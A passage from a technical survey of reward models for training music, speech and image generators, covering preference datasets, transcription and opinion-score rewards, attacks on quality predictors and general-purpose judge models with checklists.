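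Cideron and colleagues also examined why users preferred some clips to others. Users preferred the clip with the higher similarity score only 51.6% of the time, and the one with the higher sound-quality score 53.3% of the time. Removing the prompt from the reward model's input hardly changed its accuracy. Shortening the clips to three to five seconds, which is long enough to judge sound quality, lowered accuracy from 60% to 56%, so how the music develops seems to matter. The review *Aligning Generative Music AI with Human Preferences* (2025) treats these results as evidence that current metrics miss much of what listeners care about.

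### TuneJury: an open reward model for music

Kim, Lee and colleagues did not have access to MusicRL's private data. For *TuneJury* (2026), they combined four public datasets from 2025 into about 17,500 training pairs. Most of the pairs come from AIME, a set of comparisons by crowdworkers. Another dataset, SongEval, contains ratings by professional musicians. The researchers paired two of its songs when their average ratings differed by at least 0.5.

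TuneJury scores clips using features from two frozen models, CLAP and MERT. CLAP supplies features for the prompt and the clip, and MERT, which was trained on music, supplies more features for the clip. Only the scoring head, which has 2.8 million parameters, is trained on human comparisons, and this takes minutes on one graphics processor.

TuneJury correctly predicted 70.9% of choices on 2,035 held-out pairs. Accuracy ranged from 67.4% on AIME to 90.8% on SongEval, where a minimum rating gap had excluded close pairs. The difference between TuneJury's two scores is a good guide to how reliable its prediction is. It did no better than chance when the scores were almost equal, and was right about 97% of the time when they were furthest apart.

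On a benchmark of votes from Music Arena, a site for comparing music generators, TuneJury predicted 71.9% of the votes. Two of the researchers labelled 30 of the same pairs and matched the votes on 19 (63%) and 21 (70%). The sample is tiny, but a reward model could plausibly beat an individual listener, because it predicts the average voter's taste while the listener applies their own.

A model trained on SongEval's ratings scored 73.9% on the Music Arena benchmark, slightly better than the model trained on comparisons. Models can evidently learn to predict comparisons from good ratings by musicians, although people may find comparisons easier to make consistently. The two models use different backbones, which may explain the gap.

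Kim and colleagues then used TuneJury to improve generators in two ways. For each prompt, they adjusted the generator's starting noise by following the reward's gradient, without changing its weights. They also fine-tuned a small generator, FluxAudio-S, on the best 90 of its own 900 clips:

| Generator and method | TuneJury score | Distance from real music (lower is better) | CLAP score |
|---|---|---|---|
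| TangoFlux, adjusted noise | −0.98 → 0.58 | 4.26 → 2.05 | 0.150 → 0.193 |
| Stable Audio Open Small, adjusted noise | 0.16 → 0.40 | 1.07 → 1.57 | 0.196 → 0.189 |
| FluxAudio-S, gentlest fine-tuning | −0.26 → −0.10 | 1.76 → 2.05 | 0.092 → 0.111 |
| FluxAudio-S, strongest fine-tuning | −0.26 → 0.15 | 1.76 → 2.43 | 0.092 → 0.116 |

TangoFlux, which started with the lowest score, improved on every measure. The other two generators' output moved further from real music as their scores rose. When the researchers repeated the gentlest fine-tuning for several rounds, the reward fell sharply and was below its starting value by the third round.

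Kim and colleagues argue that this drift is evidence that TuneJury captures a real preference, because random noise would not produce such a consistent pattern. That conclusion seems too strong, since a reward for loudness could also rise steadily while the music became less realistic. These experiments used only automatic measures, so they don't show whether listeners would prefer the results.

### Expert pairs without a reward model

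StepAudio 3 Music skips the reward model and applies DPO directly to about 2,000 pairs chosen by music experts. This avoids the errors a reward model can make in predicting the experts' choices. As with any fixed set of pairs, however, these become less representative of the generator's output as the generator changes.

The experts considered musicality, melody and harmony, the singing, sound quality and how well each clip followed its lyrics and description. *StepAudio 3 Music Technical Report* compares the model before and after DPO:

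| Automatic measure | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Musicality (SongBench, 1–10) | 5.64 | 5.75 |
| Enjoyment (AudioBox, 1–10) | 7.63 | 7.71 |
| Production quality (AudioBox, 1–10) | 8.27 | 8.39 |
| Text–music similarity | 0.416 | 0.447 |

All the measures improved, though most of the gains were small. DPO did not train on any of these scores, so the gains are more credible than a rise in a training reward. The finished model ranked fourth on a public leaderboard of blind votes, with an Elo rating of 1105. The version before DPO was not on the leaderboard, so the votes don't show what the expert pairs contributed.

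Text–music similarity rose in StepAudio, but in MusicRL, training on users' choices alone lowered a comparable score from 0.58 to 0.55. This is plausibly because StepAudio's experts were told to consider the description, while MusicLM's users could ignore it.

### One score for many tastes

Cideron and colleagues point out that a prompt such as "upbeat workout music" can mean a retro guitar solo to one listener and a technopop beat to another. A reward model gives each clip a single score, and optimising that score can make nearly all outputs match the preference of a modest majority. Suppose 60% of voters prefer photographs to paintings for a prompt that doesn't specify a style. The Bradley–Terry reward gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the base model produces both styles equally often, the exact solution of the reward-minus-drift objective at β = 0.1 makes photographs about 58 times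 as likely as paintings, even though 40% of voters prefer paintings.

One approach is to learn a separate reward for each person. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) does this for 631 users of the Pick-a-Pic app and tests each reward on 50 held-out choices. These users had the most recorded pairs, so the experiment doesn't cover people who have made only a few choices.

Average agreement among annotators was 59.9% for HPSv2's data and 76.5% for HPSv3's. Filtering for agreement makes labels cleaner and easier to learn from, but some of the disagreement it removes is real variation in taste. A model trained only on near-unanimous pairs learns little about how strongly people disagree about the rest. Broukhim and colleagues describe another drawback in audio research: stricter filters leave fewer pairs, and the close comparisons they remove may contain useful detail.

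### Choices that overlook a missing object

Ban and colleagues found that preference votes provide little information about whether a picture contains everything in the prompt. Someone comparing two pictures may not check a long description item by item. If both pictures leave out the same object, the vote can't reflect the omission. The team therefore added separate checks for the prompt's content.

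TuneJury has a similar weakness. In one set of rated clips, its scores correlated at 0.610 with ratings for musicality but only 0.253 with ratings for text match. Two of its four datasets had no judgements of text match, since in one, people made their choices without seeing the prompts, and the other had only ratings of aesthetic qualities.

A more informative approach is to ask voters for their reasons. Huang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *VA-Judger*, showed annotators two videos with sound and asked them to pick one and mark the qualities that had decided it. Their reward model scores each video from 1 to 10 on five qualities:

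- fit to the prompt
- consistency between sound and picture
- audio quality
- video quality
- completeness and coherence

In its final stage of training, the model receives a reward for choosing the same winner as the annotator and for scoring that winner higher on the qualities the annotator marked. A missing object can then lower the score for fit to the prompt even if the video looks good. But training a generator still requires combining the five scores and deciding how much each should count.

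The same study suggests that common accuracy figures may be too optimistic for training. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the annotators on 80% of pairs when the two videos came from different generators of clearly unequal quality, but on 60% when both came from the same generator and differed only in their random seed. GRPO and best-of-N both depend on comparing outputs from the same generator.

### Ageing data and fresh votes

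Human preference data also goes out of date. PickScore's accuracy falls from 79.8% on HPSv2's test set to 65.6% on HPSv3's, which includes high-quality photographs and images from newer generators. CLIP's accuracy drops to 48.6%, slightly worse than guessing. As generators improve, obvious flaws such as extra fingers become rarer, so a model that learned to detect them has fewer cues for ranking images.

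Music reward models can also lose accuracy within months. TuneJury was trained on Music Arena votes cast up to January 2026. It agreed with only about 54% of votes from February and March and 64% of those from April. Kim and colleagues attribute part of the drop to noisier votes, and part to new generators whose clips TuneJury consistently scores too high or too low.

For the second problem, they propose a correction that needs few new votes. It leaves TuneJury unchanged and adds a constant b for each generator:

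P(A beats B) = σ[(s_A + b_A) − (s_B + b_B)]

Here s_A and s_B are TuneJury's scores for the two clips, and b_A and b_B are constants for the generators that made them. One familiar generator's constant is fixed at 0, because only the differences between constants matter. With about 100 new votes, the correction raised agreement by around five percentage points. It matched full retraining with about 4% of the data.

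This makes comparisons between generators fairer, but it can't help train one. All clips from the same generator get the same constant, so their order doesn't change, and the constant cancels out when GRPO subtracts the group's average. Improving the order requires people to make new choices between that generator's outputs. Cideron and colleagues recommend collecting these choices continuously as the generator trains, because their users had judged clips from a different version of MusicLM than the one they fine-tuned.

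## Rewards for speech: transcription errors, predicted ratings and listeners' choices

Text-to-speech output is easier to check than generated music because the prompt gives the exact words the recording should contain. A program can largely check those words, but not how natural they sound. To judge naturalness, developers use neural networks that predict listeners' ratings, or ask listeners directly.

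### Comparing a transcript with the script

An automatic speech recogniser turns the generated speech back into text. The usual score is the word error rate:

WER = (substituted words + missing words + added words) / words in the script

If the script is "Your parcel arrives on Thursday" and the transcript is "Your parcel arrives Tuesday", one word is missing and one is wrong, so the word error rate is 2/5, or 40%. The rate can exceed 100% if the transcript contains extra words. The character error rate counts characters in the same way, and researchers often prefer it for languages such as Korean.

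Word error rate comes close to a verifiable reward, but speech recognisers make mistakes of their own. *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report* (2026) gives word error rates on human recordings that range from 4% for Vietnamese to 29% for Hebrew. VoxCPM2, a speech generator in the same comparison, gets 15% in Hebrew, about half the human rate. Its speech may be easier to transcribe, though it probably doesn't pronounce Hebrew better than people do.

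Rare words cause many of these mistakes. In *Measuring the Verifier's Floor*, Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026) ran a recogniser on human readings of 500 English sentences. It missed 1.5% of common words but 32.9% of very rare ones, which occur less than about once in three million words. For two synthetic voices, it never transcribed 10–13% of very rare words correctly, even over several takes. That figure fell to 3–5% when the researchers accepted a word that any of three recognisers transcribed correctly. About half of the remaining errors may be spelling variants, such as "Bessie" for "Bessy", but the researchers had not yet run a listening test.

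In GRPO training, a name that the recogniser always gets wrong is fairly harmless, because it lowers the reward of every take in the group equally. But if an odd pronunciation happens to make the recogniser spell the name correctly, training reinforces that pronunciation.

Recognisers can also hide errors, because they use context to guess the intended text. Luo and Wan (2026), in *ASR-Roundtrip Evaluation Can Mask Context- and Convention-Dependent Reading Errors*, checked 110 passages of synthetic Chinese news speech chosen for their risk of misreading, such as sports scores and aircraft models. The voice misread 55 of them, and the transcript concealed the error in 46 of those. Some recognisers do this more than others. On 97 recordings from two voices, all with concealed errors, Qwen3-ASR wrote the intended text 40 times and Paraformer only twice.

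Even an accurate error rate gives just one number for a whole recording. *Speech Recognition Model Improves Text-to-Speech Synthesis Using Fine-Grained Reward* (Wang and Sun, 2026) uses a recogniser to give more detailed feedback within each recording.

### When related recognisers choose and grade

Speech systems often generate several takes and keep the one with the fewest transcription errors. This is best-of-N with a recogniser as the ranker. Yu and Kang (2026), in *Best-of-N TTS Evaluation is Confounded by ASR Family Alignment*, found that the measured benefit depends on which family of recognisers grades the result. They used F5-TTS, a flow-matching speech model, to make three takes of each of 1,127 sentences, and graded the chosen takes by word error rate:

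| Recogniser that chose the take | Graded by Whisper | Graded by wav2vec 2.0 | Graded by HuBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (first take) | 2.06% | 1.52% | 1.92% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 1.99% | 1.41% | 1.74% |
| Distil-Whisper, a compact version of Whisper | 1.88% | 1.45% | 1.74% |

Whisper's error rate is lower on takes chosen by its relative, Distil-Whisper, and the same pattern holds for wav2vec 2.0. The differences are small in absolute terms but large compared with the improvement best-of-N could achieve here. Using Whisper itself to choose the best of the three takes would have lowered its error rate to 1.42%. Distil-Whisper's choices delivered 26% of that possible improvement, and wav2vec 2.0's choices delivered only 8%.

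Yu and Kang therefore rank the takes with a recogniser from each family and keep the take with the best average rank. With ten takes, this lowered the mean error across the three graders from 1.83% to 1.61%. Ranking with Distil-Whisper alone gave the same mean, but more of the improvement came from the Whisper grader. None of these results involved human listeners.

Training a generator on Whisper's transcripts and then reporting Whisper's error rate probably carries the same risk.

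### Speaker similarity and predicted opinion scores

Many speech generators copy a voice from a short reference recording. Speaker similarity measures how closely the generated voice matches the reference. A speaker-verification model turns the generated speech and the reference into embeddings, and the similarity is the cosine of the angle between them, as with CLAP scores.

The other common reward is a predicted opinion score, which needs neither a script nor a reference recording. Three predictors appear again and again:

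- **UTMOS** learned from listeners' ratings of speech from 187 text-to-speech and voice-conversion systems.
- **DNSMOS** was built to evaluate software that removes background noise.
- **NISQA** learned from more than 14,000 rated speech samples and also predicts qualities such as noisiness and loudness.

Huang and Toda (2026) report in *Attacking UTMOS* that UTMOS's scores for whole systems had a rank correlation above 0.9 with human ratings in the 2022 competition that it won. Ranking individual takes from the same system is harder, as it is with CLAP.

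*GSRM*, a study from Meta, tested rating predictors on individual dialogues, most under 70 seconds long. Scores from NISQA and UTMOSv2, a newer version of UTMOS, were compared with listeners' ratings of how human the speech sounded. The correlations were between −0.19 and −0.10 for dialogues from one speech system and between 0.16 and 0.25 for dialogues from another. These scores would have been close to useless as rewards for natural conversation.

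One reason may be that the predictors measure something narrower than naturalness. *Beyond Naturalness* (2026) divides naturalness into ten qualities that listeners perceive, and finds that predictors mostly track acoustic quality. In *A Comprehensive Objective Evaluation of Modern Text-to-Speech for Turkish* (2026), synthetic speech from VITS scores 4.23 on the predictor DNSMOS Pro, while natural recordings score 3.60. Real speech can't plausibly be less natural than an imitation of it, so the predictor seems to give more weight to clean, smooth audio than to realism.

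A predicted score can still help a generator that has obvious faults. Chen, Byun and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Text-to-Speech Diffusion Models Using Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, used UTMOS as the only external reward for a version of WaveGrad 2, a diffusion speech model. The model initially scored 2.90, compared with 4.20 for human recordings. Two of the five training methods they tried lowered even the UTMOS score. Their own method, which adds the ordinary diffusion loss as a penalty, raised it to 3.65. NISQA, which they kept out of training as a check, rose from 3.74 to 4.02, and listeners preferred the result to the original model in 67% of comparisons.

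### TTS-1: three scores in one reward

*TTS-1 Technical Report* (2025) describes how the company Inworld combined transcription error, speaker similarity and DNSMOS to train its speech models. For each prompt, the model produces eight takes, and three separate networks evaluate each one. The developers put the results on a common scale from 0 to 1:

R_words = e^(−2.5 · WER)

R_voice = (cosine similarity + 1) / 2

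R_quality = (DNSMOS − 1) / 4

In the main experiment, the reward is the sum of these three numbers. GRPO then subtracts the group's average but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, which avoids amplifying tiny differences as described earlier. The developers also keep a KL penalty.

Equal weights still imply particular trade-offs, which listeners may not accept. One wrong word in a 25-word script lowers the reward by about 0.095. An extra 0.38 points on DNSMOS, or 0.19 in cosine similarity, makes up for this.

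Training on each reward alone improved its score, and training on all three together improved all three scores. On English texts of various lengths, reinforcement learning lowered the average word error rate from 7.9% to 6.3% for the smaller model and from 6.9% to 5.1% for the larger one.

About 20 people also compared the finished models with commercial systems. The larger model won 59% of its 44 comparisons with ElevenLabs, but with so few votes the margin of error is about 15 percentage points. Listeners didn't hear the versions from before reinforcement learning, so we can't tell from these comparisons whether the combined reward made the speech more pleasant to hear. None of the three scores directly measures prosody (the pitch, rhythm and stress of speech).

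### The Korean call-centre study

Shin, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *No Verifiable Reward for Prosody*, found that rewards without prosody can do real damage. They trained a speech model that generates codec tokens on about 36,000 hours of Korean, then on 18 hours of one woman's side of customer calls. Starting from this base model, they first used GRPO with a reward for clear, probable speech:

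R = 1 / (0.6 / U_c + 0.4 / U_ℓ)

U_c is 1 when the transcript has no character errors and falls towards 0 as errors increase. U_ℓ depends on the average negative log-likelihood per token and is higher when the sequence is more probable. The reward is the weighted harmonic mean of the two, so a low value in either reduces it more than in an ordinary weighted average. If U_c is 0.9 and U_ℓ is 0.3, the reward is 0.5 instead of 0.66.

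In a second GRPO run, the researchers added speaker similarity to the reward with a weight of 0.2. Separately, they trained the base model with DPO on listeners' choices. In each of three rounds, the current model generated new recordings, people labelled 200 preference pairs, and the model trained on those pairs alone, with the previous round's model as the reference.

For the final test, 27 people cast 596 votes on pairs of anonymous recordings of 50 call-centre sentences, choosing the one with more natural pitch and flow:

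| System | Character error rate | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2.90% | 1,150 |
| GRPO on transcription rewards | 2.20% | 754 |
| GRPO with speaker similarity added | 42.63% | 879 |
| DPO, round one | 5.80% | 1,097 |
| DPO, round two | 3.60% | 1,190 |
| DPO, round three | 3.30% | 1,064 |
| Supertone | 2.98% | 1,047 |
| ElevenLabs Multilingual v2 | 4.74% | 955 |
| GPT-4o-mini-tts | 2.91% | 849 |

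GRPO on transcription rewards removed about a quarter of the character errors, but pitch varied less than in the base model, and the speech became almost monotone. The base model's 396-point Elo lead means listeners would choose it about 91% of the time. A difference that large is hard to attribute to chance, even with few votes.

The researchers added speaker similarity to the reward to counter the monotony. The similarity score rose, but the model often failed to produce the token that ends a recording, so it kept generating sound after reading the text. The extra sound probably accounts for much of the 42.63% error rate, since a recogniser may transcribe it as additional characters. Listeners still rated this version 125 points above the monotone one.

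The evidence for the human preference pairs is more mixed. DPO easily beat both GRPO versions, but only round two beat the base model. Rounds one and three scored 54 and 86 points below it. Round two's 40-point lead corresponds to a win rate of about 56%, and each of the nine systems appeared in only about 130 of the 596 votes, so the lead could be due to chance. All three DPO rounds also made more character errors than the base model. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against using transcription rewards alone, but only weak evidence that 200 preference pairs per round improve an already good voice.

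The commercial systems' scores should also be read with some caution. Shin and colleagues had trained their own model on customer calls, so the test sentences suited it.

### A benchmark of predictors under attack

Developers usually choose a predictor of opinion scores because it agrees with listeners on existing recordings, but that agreement doesn't show how well it withstands deliberate attacks. Huang and Toda attacked one such predictor, UTMOS, by using its gradient to make 30 clean recordings worse while keeping their scores the same. In one run, the first change covered the speech in white noise and the UTMOS score fell sharply. Small adjustments to the noise then brought the score back up, while PESQ, a quality measure that compares a recording with its clean original, stayed low.

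A generator in training has a different incentive, because it gains by pushing the score above its starting value. Alavi and Williamson (2026), in *How Hackable Is Your Speech Quality Metric?*, built a benchmark for this case:

1. A neural audio codec encodes a recording.
2. A small network, the attacker, adds a disturbance of fixed size to the encoded version, and the codec decodes the result.
3. GRPO trains the attacker to raise the predictor's score. The attacker receives only scores, not gradients.
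4. An attack succeeds if the predicted score rises by more than 0.3 points and at least one other measure gets clearly worse. The other measures cover intelligibility, distortion, similarity to the original speech and transcription errors.

Both tests in step 4 compare the attacked recording with one that has passed through the codec without a disturbance, because the codec alone changes predicted scores. A comparison with the raw recording would have put the success rate for DNSMOS at 18.3% instead of 13.6%. The researchers also trained five attackers per predictor, because results depend heavily on the random seed. Against one fixed predictor, attackers that differed only in their seed succeeded on anywhere from 0% to 38% of recordings.

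The benchmark used 500 recordings and included SSL-MOS, a predictor that the researchers trained themselves on a standard design:

| Predictor | Average success rate | Best of five attackers | Average rise in predicted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| NISQA | 89.6% | 91.6% | 0.95 |
| SSL-MOS | 20.5% | 25.2% | 0.19 |
| DNSMOS | 13.6% | 20.0% | 0.12 |
| UTMOS | 5.7% | 7.6% | 0.14 |

Speech researchers often use NISQA as a reward. UTMOS was the most robust, but only against a fairly weak attacker that had to apply the same disturbance throughout a recording. Huang and Toda found that UTMOS is much less robust when an attacker can use its gradient.

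Alavi and Williamson ran no listening test and used automatic measures of damage to decide whether an attack had succeeded, so some of the damage may be barely audible. The successful attacks on SSL-MOS hardly lowered the quality scores predicted by UTMOS and DNSMOS.

### What patching achieved

The researchers then tried to repair SSL-MOS by adding successful attacks to its training data as preference pairs, with the undisturbed recording as the winner. They repeated this for three rounds. For comparison, they trained another copy on pairs with random disturbances of the same size, which required no attacker.

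To see whether this made SSL-MOS a safer reward, they used each version to train a small network that removes noise from speech. Training ran for 2,500 steps of GRPO without a KL penalty:

| Change after training | Original SSL-MOS | Patched on attacks | Trained on random disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reward itself | +0.26 | +0.27 | +0.33 |
| PESQ (perceived quality) | −0.23 | −0.03 | +0.02 |
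| ESTOI (intelligibility) | −0.057 | −0.038 | −0.043 |
| SI-SDR (signal relative to distortion) | −6.1 dB | −5.8 dB | −5.7 dB |

With the original predictor, the reward rose while all three independent measures fell. Patching prevented most of the loss in PESQ, but distortion increased almost as much as before. The random disturbances worked at least as well as the attacks. PESQ varied a lot between the three runs.

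Patching also had drawbacks. Two rounds cut the success rate of attacks through the original codec from 22.6% of recordings to 1.7%, but after the third round it rose to 13.7%. Attacks through a different codec succeeded more often than they had against the unpatched predictor, and attacks that used the gradient still worked almost every time. On unfamiliar kinds of speech, the predictor's rank correlation with listeners fell from 0.73 to 0.64.

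A second predictor may also miss the problem. For the noise-removal network, NISQA and UTMOS scores both rose even as the other measures fell, so the NISQA gain reported by Chen and colleagues is weaker evidence of improvement than their listeners' votes.

Alavi and Williamson also point to a text-to-speech study by Asonitis, Zuluaga Gomez and colleagues, *The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics* (2026), which found the same pattern. The optimised score rose while the scores of an independent panel fell.

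### RRPO: making the reward model harder to fool

*RRPO* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes audible reward hacking with DiffRO, a method that passes a reward model's gradient back into the speech generator, much as ReFL and DRaFT do for images. The reward model recognises emotions, and the generator was meant to sound angry, happy, sad, surprised or fearful. The generator learned to raise the reward with mouth clicks and harsh bursts on consonants such as "p" and "t".

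The researchers fine-tuned the reward model on 10,000 labelled recordings and made three changes to its training:

- **Softer labels.** A recording labelled "happy" counts as 92% happy and 2% each of the other four emotions, which discourages overconfident scores.
- **Mixed recordings.** The program blends a segment of one recording into another and divides the label between the two emotions according to the segment's length and loudness. A brief sound should then have less power to change the result.
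- **Adversarial training.** The program shifts the model's internal representation of a recording in the direction that most increases its error, then trains it to give the right answer anyway.

Twenty native Mandarin speakers rated 50 sentences from each version of the generator on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Generator | Emotion | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|
| CosyVoice2 (base model) | 3.27 | 3.65 |
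| Fine-tuned on emotional recordings | 3.52 | 3.72 |
| DiffRO | 3.65 | 3.61 |
| RRPO | 3.78 | 3.81 |

DiffRO made the speech more emotional without making it more natural, while RRPO improved both. The drop in naturalness under DiffRO is small enough to be due to chance, so the ratings alone wouldn't prove reward hacking, but the clicks are more direct evidence of it. RRPO's results are more encouraging than those of the SSL-MOS patches because listeners judged speech from a generator trained with the hardened reward. Part of the benefit may come from the labelled recordings rather than the three changes.

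### GSRM: reasons before ratings

Conventional predictors output a score without an explanation, so developers can't easily tell whether it reflects clear speech or a lack of background noise. *GSRM* replaces the score with a written assessment, followed by ratings for qualities such as intonation, pacing and expressiveness.

Meta's researchers had about seven people rate each of 6,579 synthetic dialogues, and built the training examples from 4,579 of them. A program measured the pitch, loudness and length of every vowel. GPT-4o then turned the measurements and the transcript into notes on each utterance, such as uneven pacing or well-placed emphasis. Finally, GPT-4o received the human ratings and wrote an explanation that led from the notes to those ratings. The explanations are therefore plausible reconstructions of the listeners' reasons.

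The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a language model that accepts audio, to produce the notes, explanation and ratings from the recording alone. The final score is the average of 16 attempts.

On new dialogues from the same speech system, GSRM's scores had a correlation of 0.40 with listeners' ratings, compared with 0.38 for a conventional predictor trained on the same ratings. On dialogues from a different system, the correlations were 0.47 for GSRM and 0.24 for the conventional predictor, so written reasoning seems to have helped mainly with unfamiliar speech. Leaving pitch out of the measurements lowered the correlation on the unfamiliar dialogues by more than 0.12, which fits the Korean study's finding that flat pitch sounds unnatural.

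The researchers treat 0.53, the correlation between two random halves of the listeners, as the upper limit for any predictor. This limit is too low, because half a panel gives a noisier average than the full panel used to test the predictors. If listeners' errors are independent, a perfect predictor could reach about 0.83.

The researchers also used GSRM as a reward to train a conversational speech model on 9,200 spoken prompts. In a blind comparison, people found the new model more natural than the earlier version on 82% of test prompts and less natural on 12%, with the rest tied. They also preferred its intonation, by 66% to 16%. This is much stronger evidence of what people prefer than any of the predicted opinion scores above. However, the reward also covered the wording of the answers, which may have influenced how natural they seemed.

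### Fish Audio Drama 3: one model of preference

The company Fish Audio trained its S2 speech model on three automatic rewards, for transcription accuracy, speech quality and speaker similarity, but dropped all three for the model's successor. *Fish Audio Drama 3 Technical Report* (2026) argues that these rewards work against expressive speech. A laugh or a long pause can alter the transcript, and a whispered line sounds less like a neutral reference recording. The quality score covers a whole recording, so it can't reward the delivery of a single phrase.

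Drama 3 instead learns from a single reward model trained on people's choices between pairs of takes. The reward model is a smaller speech language model whose input is the prompt, including the script and reference voices, followed by the take's audio tokens. If listeners reject takes with wrong words or the wrong voice, the reward model can learn to score such takes lower without a separate check for either error.

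For each prompt, the generator produces eight takes. The reward model's raw score s for each take becomes

z = clip((s − μ) / σ, −3, 3)

The developers measure the mean μ and standard deviation σ on separate takes, then keep them fixed. If scores drift upwards during training, the average z rises too, so the developers can spot possible reward hacking. Clipping prevents a take from earning extra reward for an extreme score.

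A take's reward is its expected win rate against the other takes in its group. The Bradley–Terry formula converts each difference in z into a win probability, and the reward is the average of these probabilities. A take whose z is 1 higher than every other take's receives 0.73. Eight nearly identical takes each receive about 0.5, and training skips groups with such small differences. Pref-GRPO also uses win rates, but it counts a narrow win the same as a clear one.

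GRPO then trains the model without a KL penalty. To limit drift, the developers take only a few small steps, each based on 1,536 prompts and 12,288 takes. During development, smaller batches and more steps led to over-optimisation. They also cap each take at about 2.5 times the expected length of its script to guard against endless recordings like those in the Korean study.

Drama 3's speech is intelligible even though its training dropped the transcription reward. On a multilingual voice-cloning benchmark, it had the lowest error rate of the systems compared in Chinese, Dutch, English, German and Turkish. This result can't be credited to the new reward, because Drama 3 also has a different architecture from S2 and more than seven times as many parameters. But since Drama 3 also uses GRPO, the result supports Shin and colleagues' view that their problem lay in the reward and not in GRPO.

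## General-purpose models as judges with written criteria

A reward model like Drama 3's needs new human choices whenever its developers want to reward something else. A judge model is a general-purpose model that accepts images or audio and takes its criteria in words. A developer who wants more legible signs or a steadier beat adds a line to the judge's instructions. Developers already train language models on open-ended writing this way. It is harder with images and audio because the judge has to perceive the output correctly before it can apply any criterion.

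### Five ways to ask

| Form | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | "Rate this picture from 1 to 10" | One number |
| Choice between two | "Which clip is better, A or B?" | A preference pair |
| Probability of "yes" | "Does this clip contain a dog barking?" | A number between 0 and 1 |
| Checklist | Several yes-or-no questions written for one prompt | The share answered "yes" |
| Weighted rubric | Separate scores for melody, rhythm, sound quality and so on | A weighted average |

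Papers use "rubric" for both checklists and weighted rubrics. A checklist changes with every prompt, while a weighted rubric usually lists the same qualities for all prompts.

The simplest judgement is an overall score, but it is coarse. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal LLMs as Customized Reward Models for Text-to-Image Generation*, attribute the coarseness to training data with only a few rating levels. If a judge gives every picture in a group 8 out of 10, GRPO gets no training signal from that group.

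The probability of "yes" gives a finer score. The reward uses only the probabilities that the judge assigns to "yes" and "no" as its next token:

R = P(yes) / [P(yes) + P(no)]

If "yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.2, the reward is 0.75. Another clip might get 0.8 and 0.08, for a reward of 0.91, although the written answer would be "yes" both times. The reward measures the judge's confidence, so a loud, distorted bark may score higher than a faint, beautifully recorded one.

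### One prompt as a checklist

Feng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RubricRL*, give the example of a white cat playing soccer with a brown dog that wears a navy-and-white striped sweater. A language model turns this prompt into criteria like those below. The verdicts are for two imaginary pictures:

| Criterion | Picture A | Picture B |
|---|---|---|
| There is exactly one white cat | 1 | 1 |
| There is exactly one brown dog | 1 | 1 |
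| The cat's fur is solid white | 1 | 0 |
| The sweater has navy and white stripes | 0 | 1 |
| The dog is playing soccer | 1 | 1 |
| The background suits a soccer game | 1 | 1 |
| The picture is sharp and free of artefacts | 1 | 0 |
| **Score** | **0.86** | **0.71** |

Picture A wins even though its sweater is plain. The checklist gives a blurred picture and a missing stripe the same penalty. Faults that aren't on the list don't affect the score, so a picture of the cat asleep in the goal would incur no penalty for that.

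For training, OpenAI's o4-mini writes several sets of criteria, selects ten, and checks every picture against each of the ten separately. *WeLM-Image* (2026) also fixes its criteria before the judge sees any pictures, so that the same standard applies to all candidates, but it shows the judge all the candidates for a prompt together. The judge used by Ban and colleagues can give a third answer, "irrelevant", when a question doesn't apply or can't be answered from the picture.

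Feng and colleagues trained several generators with this reward and measured their accuracy on GenEval, the benchmark of objects, colours and positions:

| Generator | Before training | HPSv2 reward | CLIP reward | Checklist reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3, autoregressive | 76.2% | 80.4% | 80.9% | 84.7% |
| Qwen-Image | 84.1% | 79.4% | 85.2% | 90.9% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 81.2% | 80.2% | 85.2% | 89.7% |

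HPSv2, which was trained on human choices, made both diffusion models worse at following these prompts. But the checklist's advantage is partly built in, because the instructions for selecting its ten criteria reserve six or seven places for "GenEval indicators", such as counts and positions. On DPG-Bench, which has longer prompts, the checklist led the next-best reward for Qwen-Image by only 0.3 points. Better evidence for the checklist comes from a comparison on 100 prompts, in which people chose the checklist-trained model's pictures most often.

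Yes-or-no verdicts worked better than graded ones (84.7% against 81.7% on GenEval), and ten criteria worked better than four (84.7% against 78.7%). In a check of 1,000 criteria, o4-mini matched human verdicts 94.8% of the time. If its errors were independent, all ten verdicts on a picture would be right about 59% of the time, which is a problem when two pictures differ by a single criterion. Many of its mistakes were in counting objects such as overlapping zebras or tangled bicycles, and they were more common in poor pictures. The weakest generator did not improve at counting.

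### How often judges agree with people

Whole pictures are harder to judge than single criteria. *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (2026) compares model judges with experts on pairs of outputs from recent generators. On its hardest source of image prompts, the judges agreed with the experts on only 47–66% of pairs. Across all four of the benchmark's tasks, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the experts on 66–75% of pairs, GPT-4o on 59% and people on more than 90%. It contains only pairs on which experts largely agreed, which raises the human figure. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

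A judge can also learn from human choices without losing its ability to explain itself. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RationalRewards*, trained a model with 8 billion parameters to write its reasons before its scores. The data had preferences but no explanations, so a larger model, Qwen3-VL-32B, supplied them:

1. The larger model sees two pictures, the prompt and the human choice. It explains the choice and scores both pictures from 1 to 4 on faithfulness to the text, physical and visual quality, and any lettering.
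2. It then tries to recover the choice from the pictures and its explanation, without the answer. About 72% of explanations pass this test, and the rest are discarded.
3. The larger model also scores each picture alone, with the explanation as a hint, because training a generator requires scores for single pictures.
4. The smaller model learns to produce the explanations and scores without seeing the human choice.

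The training set had 50,000 pairs for image generation and 30,000 for image editing. The table gives the percentage of human choices that each judge predicted for image generation:

| Judge | Multimodal RewardBench 2 | GenAI-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, the starting model | 59.4 | 55.1 |
| Same model, trained on the larger model's unguided judgements | 57.4 | 59.3 |
| RationalRewards | 64.2 | 69.8 |
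| Qwen3-VL-32B, the larger model | 64.1 | 66.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.5 | 66.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4 | 73.1 |

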